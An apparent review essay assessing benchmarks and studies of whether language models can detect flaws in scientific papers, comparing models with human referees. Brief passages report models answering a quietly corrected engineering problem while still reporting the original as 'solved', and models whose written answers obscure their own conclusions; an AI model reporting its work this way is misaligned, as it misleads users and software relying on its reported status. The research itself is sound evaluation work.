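A recall of 70% means little without knowing what a human referee would score. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few direct comparisons. Its benchmark, LimitGen, sorts limitations into 11 types under four headings: methodology, experimental design, analysis of results, and literature review. The types include inappropriate datasets, too few baselines, and the lack of an ablation study (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes).

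For the synthetic half of LimitGen, human annotators chose which limitations would suit each of 500 papers on language processing, and GPT-4o made the edits. People then checked all the results and kept 1,000 examples, rewriting 112 of them. Models got a hint about which of the four headings to examine and could name three limitations. On a sample of 100 examples scored by people, the human baseline was 82.0%, against 45.9% for GPT-4o and 54.8% for MARG, a system of several cooperating agents. (Letting GPT-4o look up related papers raised it to about 62%.)

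The other half consists of real criticisms from reviews of 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2025. Of all the distinct limitations raised by the models or the reviewers, only about 15% were raised by both. A model may raise a good point that the reviewers missed, but the people who rated GPT-4o's criticisms for soundness gave them an average of only 2.84 out of 5.

Human reviewers did much worse in *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which did not use planted flaws. The researchers collected the criticisms that human and automated reviewers had made of 1,000 machine-learning papers, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to remove the invalid ones, and treated the rest as the list of true flaws. Human reviews contained 34.3% of the critical flaws on that list. Among the automated systems, CycleReviewer found 24.0%, DeepReview 33.2% and Reviewer2 59.1%.

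The problem is that each reviewer's criticisms help form the list of flaws that all reviewers are scored against. A reviewer who makes many plausible criticisms adds them to the list, which raises that reviewer's recall and lowers everyone else's. A flaw that no reviewer noticed doesn't count against anyone. A lightweight model also judges which criticisms are valid, though experts often disagree about this.

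PRISM also measures whether reviewers put critical flaws ahead of minor ones, and humans, CycleReviewer and DeepReview all score about 0.97 out of 1. Phan and colleagues take such scores as a sign that models prioritise about as well as people. But the measure is a weak test of whether reviewers can judge severity, because it gives a critical flaw only twice the weight of a minor one and reduces the weight only gradually for flaws listed later. A review that listed three typos before its one fatal objection would still score 0.84.

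Human recall was 82% in LimitGen and 34% in PRISM, and most of the difference must come from the task. In LimitGen, people knew roughly where to look for a flaw that others had already judged serious. The PRISM reviewers had written ordinary reviews, without knowing that anyone would mark them against a pooled list.

Experiments that test human reviewers with planted errors are much older than language models. Godlee and colleagues (1998) and Schroter and colleagues (2008) both sent reviewers papers containing deliberate errors. Xi and colleagues, reviewing the literature, write that controlled studies have found experts may miss major errors and still recommend acceptance. So a model that misses a third of the planted flaws isn't necessarily worse than the reviewer it would assist.

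But those human rates can't be compared directly with the FLAWS score. The people who build a test choose how hard the errors are, and Xi and colleagues removed the ones that a model could find. They also told the models to look for errors and gave them ten attempts. A referee writing an ordinary report may stop after one fatal problem or notice a small error and not mention it, and both would count as misses. The studies also differ in subject and in the number of errors per paper. A fair comparison needs people and models to review the same altered papers under the same instructions.

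### What planted flaws leave out

The most serious weakness of these tests is that a planted flaw tends to contradict the rest of the paper. Researchers who design a study badly write the whole paper around that design, so the methods, results and conclusions fit together. An editor who changes one formula in a sound paper leaves behind results that came from the original formula. In the collusion paper, a reader could notice that a bonus of 0.1 doesn't fit with colluders getting 30% of their targets. Xi and colleagues asked for errors that stay consistent throughout the paper, and their annotators saw no surface inconsistencies. However, the models couldn't rerun the experiments, so the results still came from the original method.

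A model can therefore catch many planted flaws by checking whether the parts of a paper agree. This is useful, and human referees are often bad at it, but it doesn't require knowing whether the method was good. The invented X-ray study has no false statements or inconsistent numbers. Its flaw is the chest tubes in the images, and to plant one like it, a researcher would have to take a sound study and change its data without saying so. The tests include almost no flaws of this kind, though field knowledge matters most for catching them.

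Language models also wrote most of the planted flaws. Nguyen and colleagues worry that these errors may lean toward mistakes that models easily detect, which would inflate recall. They inspected 40 of their own planted errors and judged 33 valid. In FLAWS, people checked 118 and accepted 110. The rate for SPECS was much lower, at 22 of 35, probably because Biswas and colleagues asked whether a review should mention the error, which is a stricter test than whether it is an error at all. One remedy is to use mistakes that authors really made, as the benchmark SPOT does.

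A model can usually judge the answers fairly reliably when flaws are planted, because it has a specific error to look for, which is much easier than deciding whether a criticism is right. In FLAWS, the automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases, and in SPECS, people endorsed 39 of 40 verdicts. The exception is LimitGen, where GPT-4o scored the open model Qwen-2.5-72B at 47.1%, while people scored it at 31.5% on a smaller sample. The human baseline fell only from 86.0% to 82.0% when people did the judging. GPT-4o had to decide whether a limitation was of the right general type, and it may have been too lenient with vague answers.

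False alarms matter more. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments, and nobody checked whether the rest were correct. Scoring by recall alone favors models that comment this much, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. Reviewer3, a commercial tool that deliberately keeps its reviews short, caught only 30 of Litvak's errors and 26.5% of those in the eight-field test, but an editor might still prefer its reports.

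Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false objections, by running every system on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. That rate covers only definite claims that something is wrong, because a model had first filtered out low-confidence and debatable points. Objections to the mathematics were far less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

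Votes on OpenAIReview's public website also give some indication of precision, though users voted on only 2.5% of the comments shown. They liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model that sorted the dislikes attributed 38.5% to false alarms and another 17.3% to trivial points.

The range of fields is also narrow. FLAWS, SPECS and PRISM all use AI papers, and so does nearly all of LimitGen. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 16 limitations planted in biomedical papers, and it found five. Xi and colleagues added 115 errors in other areas of computer science, and GPT 5 located 46.3% of them at k = 10, a slightly higher share than in machine learning. The newer tests include papers from psychology, astrophysics and genomics, but only a few from each, and none focuses on the laboratory work that Gilestro and Li have in mind.

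### A result that would settle it

In a decisive test, specialists in several fields, including at least one laboratory science, would add flaws they had met in practice to papers. They would then revise the rest of each paper, including the numbers, so that nothing gave the flaw away. Other specialists would keep only the flaws that ought to change an editor's decision. Current models and working referees would receive the same papers, some altered and some clean, with an ordinary request for a report. Finally, specialists who didn't know which reports came from a model would check every serious objection.

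To replace a methods referee, a system should catch at least as many of the decisive flaws as a typical specialist in each field, and raise no more false objections to the clean papers. A system that only adds a second opinion could be good enough even if it caught fewer decisive flaws, as long as it caught some that the referees missed and raised few enough objections for someone to check.

Comparing flaws that contradict the rest of the paper with flaws that don't would be just as informative. If a model that catches 70% of today's planted flaws caught nearly as many when the papers no longer contradicted themselves, that would be strong evidence that it can judge methods. If it caught far fewer, the current scores would mostly measure how well models notice contradictions.

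## Do models find mistakes that authors really made?

In mathematics, the best systems of 2026 find most of the known mistakes that researchers have tested them on. It is still unclear how well they find mistakes in experiments, mainly because the collections of real mistakes contain very few design errors.

Real mistakes are less likely than planted ones to contradict the rest of the paper, but researchers can collect only the mistakes that somebody has already noticed.

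### Ninety-one admitted errors

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from PubPeer, a website where readers comment anonymously on published research, and from papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. That left 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields, including biology, medicine and materials science. The papers' authors had corrected 59 of the errors and issued retractions for the other 32.

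| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 |
| Duplicated or manipulated figure | 27 |
| Values that disagree between text, tables and figures | 18 |
| Statistical reporting | 4 |
| Wrong or mislabelled material | 3 |
| Experimental set-up | 2 |

Only two of the 91 errors are in the category for missing controls and misreported protocols, partly because of how the errors were selected. Son and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard reports that nobody could confirm without outside data or code, which would probably have excluded a complaint about the chest tubes in the invented X-ray study. They also tried the preprint servers for biology and medicine, but gave up after retrieving 14 papers. Authors who chose a poor control may also never have to publish a correction, since nothing they reported was false.

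The scores are out of date, but people still cite them. Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location. OpenAI's o3 did best in spring 2025, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors, and none of the other eight configurations found more than 6.0%.

Those averages combine very different results for different types of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors and none of the duplicated figures. Its total was therefore low in large part because it failed to compare pictures, which has little to do with judging methods.

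The precision figures may be too low, because Son and colleagues counted every objection that wasn't on their list as false. Xi and colleagues point out that many withdrawn preprints never went through peer review and may contain errors besides the one the authors gave for withdrawing them. But when specialists checked the objections to a few papers in mathematics and materials science, they found only one unlisted objection that was correct, about a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres.

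One of the false objections resembles a beginner's mistake. o3 marked a materials science paper as inconsistent because it gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006–0.016 M in one place and 0.2 M elsewhere. The lower figure was the concentration in the final mixture, and the higher one was the concentration of the acid before it was added. The paper didn't write out the dilution, but a chemist would hardly have needed it to.

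### Google's tool on 29 faulty proofs

Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's PAT on the part of SPOT that suits it best, the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with an error in an equation or proof. These papers contained 29 errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single prompt, while PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

PAT divides a paper into thematic segments that can overlap and don't have to be continuous runs of pages, so a theorem in the main text can sit in the same segment as its proof in the appendix. Each segment gets a light, medium or high amount of computation, depending on how dense and complex it is. Ten runs of a single prompt aren't coordinated in this way, so several may concentrate on the same few pages while the rest go unchecked.

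Finding ten more of the 29 errors is a large gain, but with so few errors, the uncertainty is large. If these 29 were a random sample of such errors, PAT's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

More importantly, Jayaram and colleagues report no count of false alarms for this test. They checked whether each report contained the known error, so a tool that objected to every lemma would have scored 100%. Other work suggests that false alarms vary widely between models. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5-based system had flagged in published AI papers, and judged 83.2% of them to be real. By contrast, three open models tested in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) claimed to see "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one of them, Gemma 3 27B,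 did so for almost all.

Jayaram and colleagues list o3's old 21.1% beside their own two results but warn that the numbers aren't directly comparable. The old score covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated figures. Their grader was also more generous than SPOT's, since it accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error, although one author audited every grade. o3's score on equations and proofs is a closer comparison. It reached 62.6% in four attempts, which is higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in one attempt. So the apparent jump from 21% to 55% greatly exaggerates how much models improved in that year.

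Another worry is that a model could learn of a mistake from its training data or the web instead of finding it in the paper. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024 onwards so that the models of the time wouldn't have been trained on them, but newer models are more likely to have been. PAT can also search the web, where it could find arXiv's public withdrawal notices.

Working mathematicians have also had mixed results. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof he had co-written in 2023 and had long doubted. This is good evidence of precision, at least when he used the AI, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

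The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. According to his abstract, which Marginal Revolution posted in *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers is a very small sample, but economic theory consists largely of proofs, so a high score on the SPOT proofs doesn't guarantee success even on other proofs.

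### What authors at two conferences reported

Google has also offered PAT to authors before they submitted their papers. It ran pilots at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in November 2025 and at ICML in January 2026. PAT used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to review more than 4,700 submissions, and some authors answered a survey.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 respondents) | ICML (733 respondents) |
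|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or wholly grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT identified substantive gaps in theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | no figure | 31% |

A "substantive gap" meant a significant error in a theoretical result that took more than an hour to fix. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months, and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. The pilots are a useful complement to SPOT because authors really made these errors, in unpublished work that could not have been in any model's training data.

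Jayaram and colleagues think ICML's rate was three times as high because its authors are less rigorous about mathematics than theorists are. That's plausible, but the two conferences also used different versions of PAT. The respondents represent fewer than one in five submissions, and authors whose papers PAT had helped were probably more likely to respond. The percentages also depend on the authors' own judgement of what counted as an error, and don't measure how many errors PAT missed.

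At STOC, 44% of respondents did not rate the feedback as mostly factual, yet almost everyone found it helpful. Authors know their own proofs well enough to reject a bad objection, so feedback can help them even when some of it is wrong.

Only the ICML version covered experiments. Jayaram and colleagues had extended it to look for confounding factors and missing comparisons, and 31% of survey respondents ran new experiments as a result. That figure could include both authors whose original design couldn't support the claim and authors who only thought a referee might ask for the same experiments.

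### Why experiments are harder to check than proofs

A reader who doubts a step in a proof can try to derive it, and a single counterexample is enough to show that it is wrong. With an experimental paper, the reader has to trust a description of events they did not see, and it may omit the fact needed to resolve the doubt.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents redid a published analysis of international survey data. In the 1996 survey, the household income variable used 999,996 for people who hadn't answered. The original researchers had to decide how to handle those people, and they made three other such choices in constructing the sample. All four appear only in the archived analysis code, not in the article or its supplement. Without that code, the agents had to guess, and defensible guesses changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents.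 A referee with only the article couldn't have known to question these choices.

Missing facts can also lead a model to invent errors. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) looked into the claim with Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, who checked a few papers he knew. The first supposed error was in a paper on how the metal content of galaxies changes over time. Claude objected that the agreement between simulations and observations relied on mixing calibrations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Claude's proposed correction, however, relied on a calibration that astronomers generally avoid because of its known uncertainties.

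Torrey looked at too few of the 872 to estimate how many are wrong. But his objection to this one depended on the field's experience with a measurement, which a reader could not learn by checking the paper's logic, however carefully. Castillo-Ramirez's results in mathematics were very different, since a specialist checked five flags and confirmed all five.

### Six models and a gesture classifier

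Some empirical papers do contain enough evidence to reveal their flaws. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, examined a 2021 paper by Liu and Szirányi on using drone video to recognise the gestures of people who need rescue. Liu and Szirányi filmed six people, put 90% of the samples in the training set and 10% in the test set, and reported about 99% accuracy on both. Varga infers that they split the samples at random, which would put all six people in both sets. The classifier could then do well by learning those six people's builds and ways of moving. Such a split causes the same kind of data leakage as the overlapping patients in the invented X-ray study.

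Varga gave the paper to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. All six concluded that the training and test sets weren't independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that gesture-recognition systems usually score 70–90% on people who weren't in their training data, which is the sort of comparison a specialist would make.

Varga asked the models whether the procedure was free from data leakage, and told them to look in particular at the learning curves and the confusion matrix (a table showing which gestures the classifier mixed up). This came close to telling them what the mistake was, although Varga calls the test blind because the models saw no earlier critique. The test also lacked a comparison paper without a leak, so the models might have answered the same way about a sound study.

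The agreement of six models is also weaker support than it looks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Varga also lacked the confirmation from the authors that SPOT requires. The case does show that models of early 2026 could recognise a textbook leak in a real paper when someone pointed them towards it. One paper can't show how often they would raise such a leak in an ordinary review, or whether they could spot a flaw that only people in the field know about.

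### Mistakes in code and data

The largest controlled comparison comes from the social sciences. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial led by the Institute for Replication, which rechecks published research. The trial assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some were AI-led, which meant that people had to put everything through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

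Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for errors in its code and data, and propose two further checks on its conclusions. The organisers already knew of coding errors in the studies but hadn't made them public. The errors included badly merged datasets, wrongly defined variables and mismatches between the code and the article. An error counted as major if it could in principle affect the study's claims.

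| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good checks | 29 of 33 | 30 of 35 | 22 of 35 |

The teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as the teams that could use it freely. This counts against the expectation that a person with a model will do at least as well as a person alone. The last row is the closest measure of judging methods, because a good check had to bear on whether the study's empirical strategy was valid. The AI-led teams did worse than the others on this measure, but they were far from hopeless.

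The trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its results are weak evidence about current models. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best recall on its benchmark for policy-evaluation papers rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. However, that benchmark scores errors against a fixed codebook, so it is more like the planted-flaw tests than like the trial.

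Studies from 2026 show that agents have become much better at reproducing results, which is one part of the job. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the analysis code. The three best agents found an effect in the same direction as the original more than 85% of the time, and their estimates fell within the original's 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 221 tasks from 54 papers, along with the original code, and describes such agents as increasingly reliable at carrying out established analyses.

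Neither study tests whether an agent can tell a good method from a bad one, since an agent that accurately repeats a confounded analysis gets full marks.

A failed reproduction doesn't prove that a paper is flawed. The survey on agent swarms mentions an agent that tried to repeat calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Some of those concerns may be unjustified, because agents also fail to reproduce sound work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent, Faraday, failed to replicate several results that the agent's developers are confident were rigorous and honestly reported.

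Access to the code helps models find real mistakes. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of time-series analyses caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed, such as data loaded in reverse order and trading data treated as if markets opened 365 days a year. Agents with extra specialised instructions paid more attention to the statistical inference. For example, they objected when an analyst started a supposedly global search from the results of an earlier search. These flaws are serious, but anyone who knows the statistical method and reads the code closely can see them. Flaws in a laboratory protocol usually don't appear in any code.

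### Testing reviewers before the answer is known

For empirical fields, the most convincing test would collect reviews before the mistakes are found. A new replication project could make this possible. Models and specialists would each review the original papers and list their most serious objections before the project began, so no model could have learned the outcome in training or looked it up. The agent-swarm survey cites large projects that reproduced 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, so a new project would probably find many failures.

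The sample would need both studies that replicate and studies that don't. ReplicatorBench already includes both kinds, as the Center for Open Science explains in *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, so an agent has to recognise when a result fails to replicate. Predicting failure wouldn't be enough, because reviewers can often guess well from a small sample size and a surprising claim. The replicators would have to trace as many failures as they could to a cause, such as a contaminated reagent or a badly chosen control, and specialists would then check whether any reviewer had named that cause.

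Each model should also review every paper twice, once from the article alone and once with the data, code and full protocol. If models named the true causes about as often as specialists did, with no more false objections to the studies that held up, their success with proofs would have carried over to experiments. If they did so only with the extra material, journals could fix much of the problem by requiring authors to supply it. If models still failed with the extra material while specialists succeeded, the specialists would have to be relying on something that authors don't write down or that models can't use.

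## Do models lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

Suppose a model reviews the invented X-ray study and doesn't mention the chest tubes. It may never have learned that doctors keep X-raying a collapsed lung after they insert a tube. It may have learned this but failed to use it when reviewing a paper about classifiers. Or it may have considered the tubes and judged them too minor to mention. The review would look the same in each case, but reminding the model of the tubes would do little good if it had already considered them and misjudged their importance.

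### An experiment that would tell them apart

A researcher could find out by putting several requests to the same model, each in a fresh session so that one answer can't influence the next:

1. Review the paper.
2. Without seeing the paper, say what X-rays of patients treated for a collapsed lung usually show.
3. Review a version of the paper with one neutral sentence added, saying that some of the images show a chest tube.
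4. Rank a list of objections, with the tubes among them, by how much each weakens the paper's claims.

If a model can't answer the question about X-rays but objects to the tubes once the added sentence mentions them, it lacked the knowledge. If it answers the question but leaves the tubes out of its ordinary review, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. If its review mentions the tubes but ranks them below a missing citation, it misjudged the severity of the problem.

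Every flawed paper would need a matching version without the flaw, such as an X-ray study whose team had removed all images with tubes. Otherwise, a model that objects to everything would do well. Some versions should include an irrelevant extra sentence, since any addition might draw attention to the images. Radiologists and statisticians should answer the same questions. The statisticians' answers would show how people without field knowledge respond, and the researcher could check whether the models' answers resemble theirs.

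None of the studies below does all of this, but several do part of it.

### Breaking a paper's reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych looked only at ordinary reviews. They took 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences and had GPT-4o-mini make 391 edits that broke the links between results, conclusions and findings, the upper links in their four-level model of a paper. Some edits changed a finding, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion, such as "an even greater improvement of 7%" that nobody had measured, alongside a 5% gain in accuracy. The rest weakened a result but left the conclusion unchanged. Another 540 edits were harmless, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving the tables to the end.

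Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 set-ups, from GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt to models trained on real peer reviews. Each one reviewed the original paper and all its altered versions. They measured how much the reviews changed in the number of comments on topics related to soundness, the share of positive statements, and the score. The harmful edits did not change the reviews significantly more than the harmless ones on any of these measures, in any set-up.

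That could also happen if the measures were too blunt, so Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer called Oracle. It paraphrased an existing review of the original paper and, for the harmful edits only, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. Oracle's reviews did differ significantly on all three measures. To compare systems, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

z = |average change after harmful edits − average change after harmless edits| ÷ standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits

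and averaged it over the three measures. Oracle scored 1.70, and the best real system, Reviewer2, scored 0.13.

Oracle's task was easier than it seems, though, because it only paraphrased, whereas the real systems rewrote much of their review whenever anything in the paper changed. After a harmless edit, the old and new reviews shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the system. If a system reported a few of the broken links, so many other changes could easily hide the effect. The experiment therefore shows that broken reasoning had no detectable effect on the average review, but not that the systems always missed it.

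The models are also old, and include GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and the small model Phi-4, all from 2024. The AAAI review system, which ran on GPT-5, later caught two thirds of the planted "story" flaws, a category that includes claims the evidence doesn't support.

Dycke and Gurevych think that models know a lot but reason badly, and that they do better on other error tests because those tests reward memory. For example, spotting a mistake in a standard formula takes recall and very little reasoning. But none of their edits changed the method, which is where they think a reviewer needs background knowledge. Their result is evidence that something besides missing field knowledge goes wrong in AI reviews, but it doesn't show whether the models have enough field knowledge. They also couldn't tell whether the systems had overlooked the relevant passages or had read them and missed the fallacy.

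### Conclusions that don't reach the reader

A model might also detect a problem but not report it clearly. Two studies from autumn 2026 compared what models write by default with what they have concluded.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied a research question. The main test used 40 questions from papers that were newly accepted at COLM, a conference on language models, and had appeared after the models' training. Each model searched the earlier literature and wrote a normal answer. Then, in a fresh session, it was given the same earlier papers and had to answer yes or no.

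OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its normal answers made this plain. Most of its other answers called the question open but then described related work as having covered most of it. The gap between these two rates ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points across the six leading systems. Astra was also 96% accurate on a set that mixed studied and unstudied questions, which helps rule out that it scored well on these 40 questions by always answering "no". In a comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged better and had larger gaps.

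When Zyskind assembled the answer from Astra's yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers, the share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%. Asking models to state their judgement first had a much smaller effect, because the rest of the answer then made that judgement unclear.

This study concerns novelty, and hedging about novelty is often defensible because closely related work usually exists. AI models also did the labelling. Even so, the gap suggests that Dycke and Gurevych's null result may be partly due to how models write reviews.

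Mechanics problems give a cleaner test, because a researcher can prove that a problem has no solution. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, changing one value or assumption in each pair to make the second version impossible. One pair describes a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Under the stated loads, the left end of the beam lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the same end 2.84 mm below its starting position. The model has to finish its reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt contains no warning that a problem may be faulty.

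Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems, but all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as solved. Software that read only the reported status would have missed the flaw.

On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, the older Sonnet 5 instead ran a check that should have exposed the flaw, but drew the wrong conclusion from the result. In the beam problem, it took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

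Skill at mechanics doesn't explain which models rejected the impossible problems. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 sound problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only seven of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Three models, including GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5, rejected all 30, so newer models can avoid this weakness.

### Pairs of experiment designs

Research methods seldom allow that kind of proof. With Tampered ML, Ebadian and colleagues came as close as anyone has, by making one design worse than another in a single known respect. They started from 981 papers that the three flagship machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or spotlights, and built each pair in four steps:

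1. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 listed the details of one central experiment, marking anything the paper left out as unspecified, and turned the list into a proposal. Further model calls checked the proposal against the paper.
2. Opus 4.6 planned one flaw and edited it into a copy. A typical proposal runs to about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changes 2% of the text.
3. Automatic checks threw out edits that matched another experiment in the paper, edits that wouldn't change what a researcher actually did, and flaws that a reader couldn't recognise from the proposal alone. They also removed pairs in which odd wording gave the altered version away.
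4. Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that a panel of models already got right. That left 1,858.

The most common flaw is a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the factor under test. It appears in about a fifth of the pairs. In an unfair comparison, one method gets an advantage such as more tuning. A measurement mismatch means the metric doesn't fit the claim. Some edits block the mechanism under study by removing the only situation in which it could help. Others break a condition that a theorem needs, make the comparison degenerate, or make the evaluation circular. Data leakage accounts for only 2.8%.

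One pair was a practice example for the people who checked the benchmark. In the flawed version, the researchers choose their hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) by trying different values on the test set. The reported accuracy is then too high, because they have picked settings that happen to suit those test examples. The flawed version also includes the phrase "Following established best practices", which sounds rigorous but doesn't change the experiment.

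Anyone with general methods knowledge should get that pair right. Most of the other pairs are subtler, but Ebadian and colleagues favoured papers that a competent researcher from another part of machine learning could follow. Tampered ML is therefore a good test of whether models use their knowledge of methods, but a poor test of whether they know enough about a specialised field.

The model under test reads the research question and both designs and picks the sounder design. It judges each pair twice, once with the original design first and once with it second. Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it judged, or 73.5% if its refusals count as errors.

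### Right in one order, wrong in the other

Opus 4.6 picked the original in about 66% of single presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair that it got right in just one order adds half as much to the 66% as a pair it got right twice. If *x* is the percentage of pairs that it got right only once, then

66 = 43 + *x*/2, so *x* = 46.

Opus 4.6 was wrong both times on the remaining 11%, so in most of its failures it contradicted itself. The same holds for Opus 5 on a smaller scale. The two strongest models picked the original in 86–88% of single presentations, which implies that Opus 5 got roughly 16–20% of pairs right once and about 2–6% wrong twice.

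A model that always chose the first design would contradict itself on every pair when the order was swapped, even if it knew nothing about methods. To rule this out, Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read the explanations that models gave when they chose correctly in only one order. An explanation passed if it identified what the edit had changed, what the replacement was, and why the change harmed the experiment. Opus 4.6's explanations passed in 801 of 871 cases, or 92%. Across 19 models, 85.5% of explanations passed, and only eight of 8,781 identified no flaw.

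For about 43% of all pairs, Opus 4.6 explained the flaw correctly with the two designs in one order and preferred the flawed design when the order was reversed. Opus 4.6 had also written the flaws itself. This is the best evidence so far that models have knowledge of methods that they fail to apply.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two designs differ by only a few sentences. A model that picks the original has to justify its choice by criticizing those differences, so a fluent model could produce the right argument even if it picked the original by chance. The explanations show that Opus 4.6 could construct the argument, but not that it judged the argument to be the stronger one. Making that judgment may take field knowledge, such as how much a little extra tuning usually improves a result. A model that found the two cases about equally strong could choose based on something as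 trivial as which design came first.

Models usually did better when the original design came first. When it came second, several were less confident and took longer to think, even on pairs they got right in both orders. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how the model judges the original.

In explaining a wrong choice, one model wrote that the captions in a design leaked information about the answers, but it still preferred that design because the leak was "explicitly disclosed" rather than "an unspecified procedure". Another preferred a flawed design because it followed common practice in visual reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from images. Sometimes a model claimed to remember the source paper but misquoted it. Ebadian and colleagues found these patterns by reading explanations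 and don't report how common each one is.

### How much a hint helps

Ebadian and colleagues also gave models hints on 896 of the harder pairs, those that at least one of three strong models had failed. Telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one of the designs contained a deliberate flaw raised their both-orders accuracy. Also naming the type of flaw produced the largest further gain. Both models improved, too, when they were not told about a flaw but received separate reviews that sorted each design's problems into critical, notable and minor. Opus 4.7 did best with all of these hints combined, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing more once it knew the type of flaw.

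Models do better when told only that a flaw exists, which suggests they have knowledge they don't otherwise use. Naming the type of flaw also narrows the search, as Varga's question about leakage did for the gesture study. A model told to look for data leakage can ignore differences unrelated to how the researchers use their data.

Chance may also account for some of the gains. The 896 pairs are ones that models had failed, and a model that fails once may succeed on the next run, as GPT 5 did with some of the FLAWS errors. A second attempt without a hint would probably have scored higher too, so the effect of the hints can be separated from chance only if Ebadian and colleagues reran the no-hint condition on these pairs.

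Other instructions make a model harsher without making it more discerning. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from ICLR submissions, leaving out the results. They labeled each proposal sound or unsound based on reviewers' soundness scores for the full paper. Twelve models then judged the proposals one at a time, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict prompt to assume low soundness unless the design was clearly strong.

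| Average of 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals rejected | 26.0% | 80.1% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Mean of the two rates | 58.9% | 58.2% |

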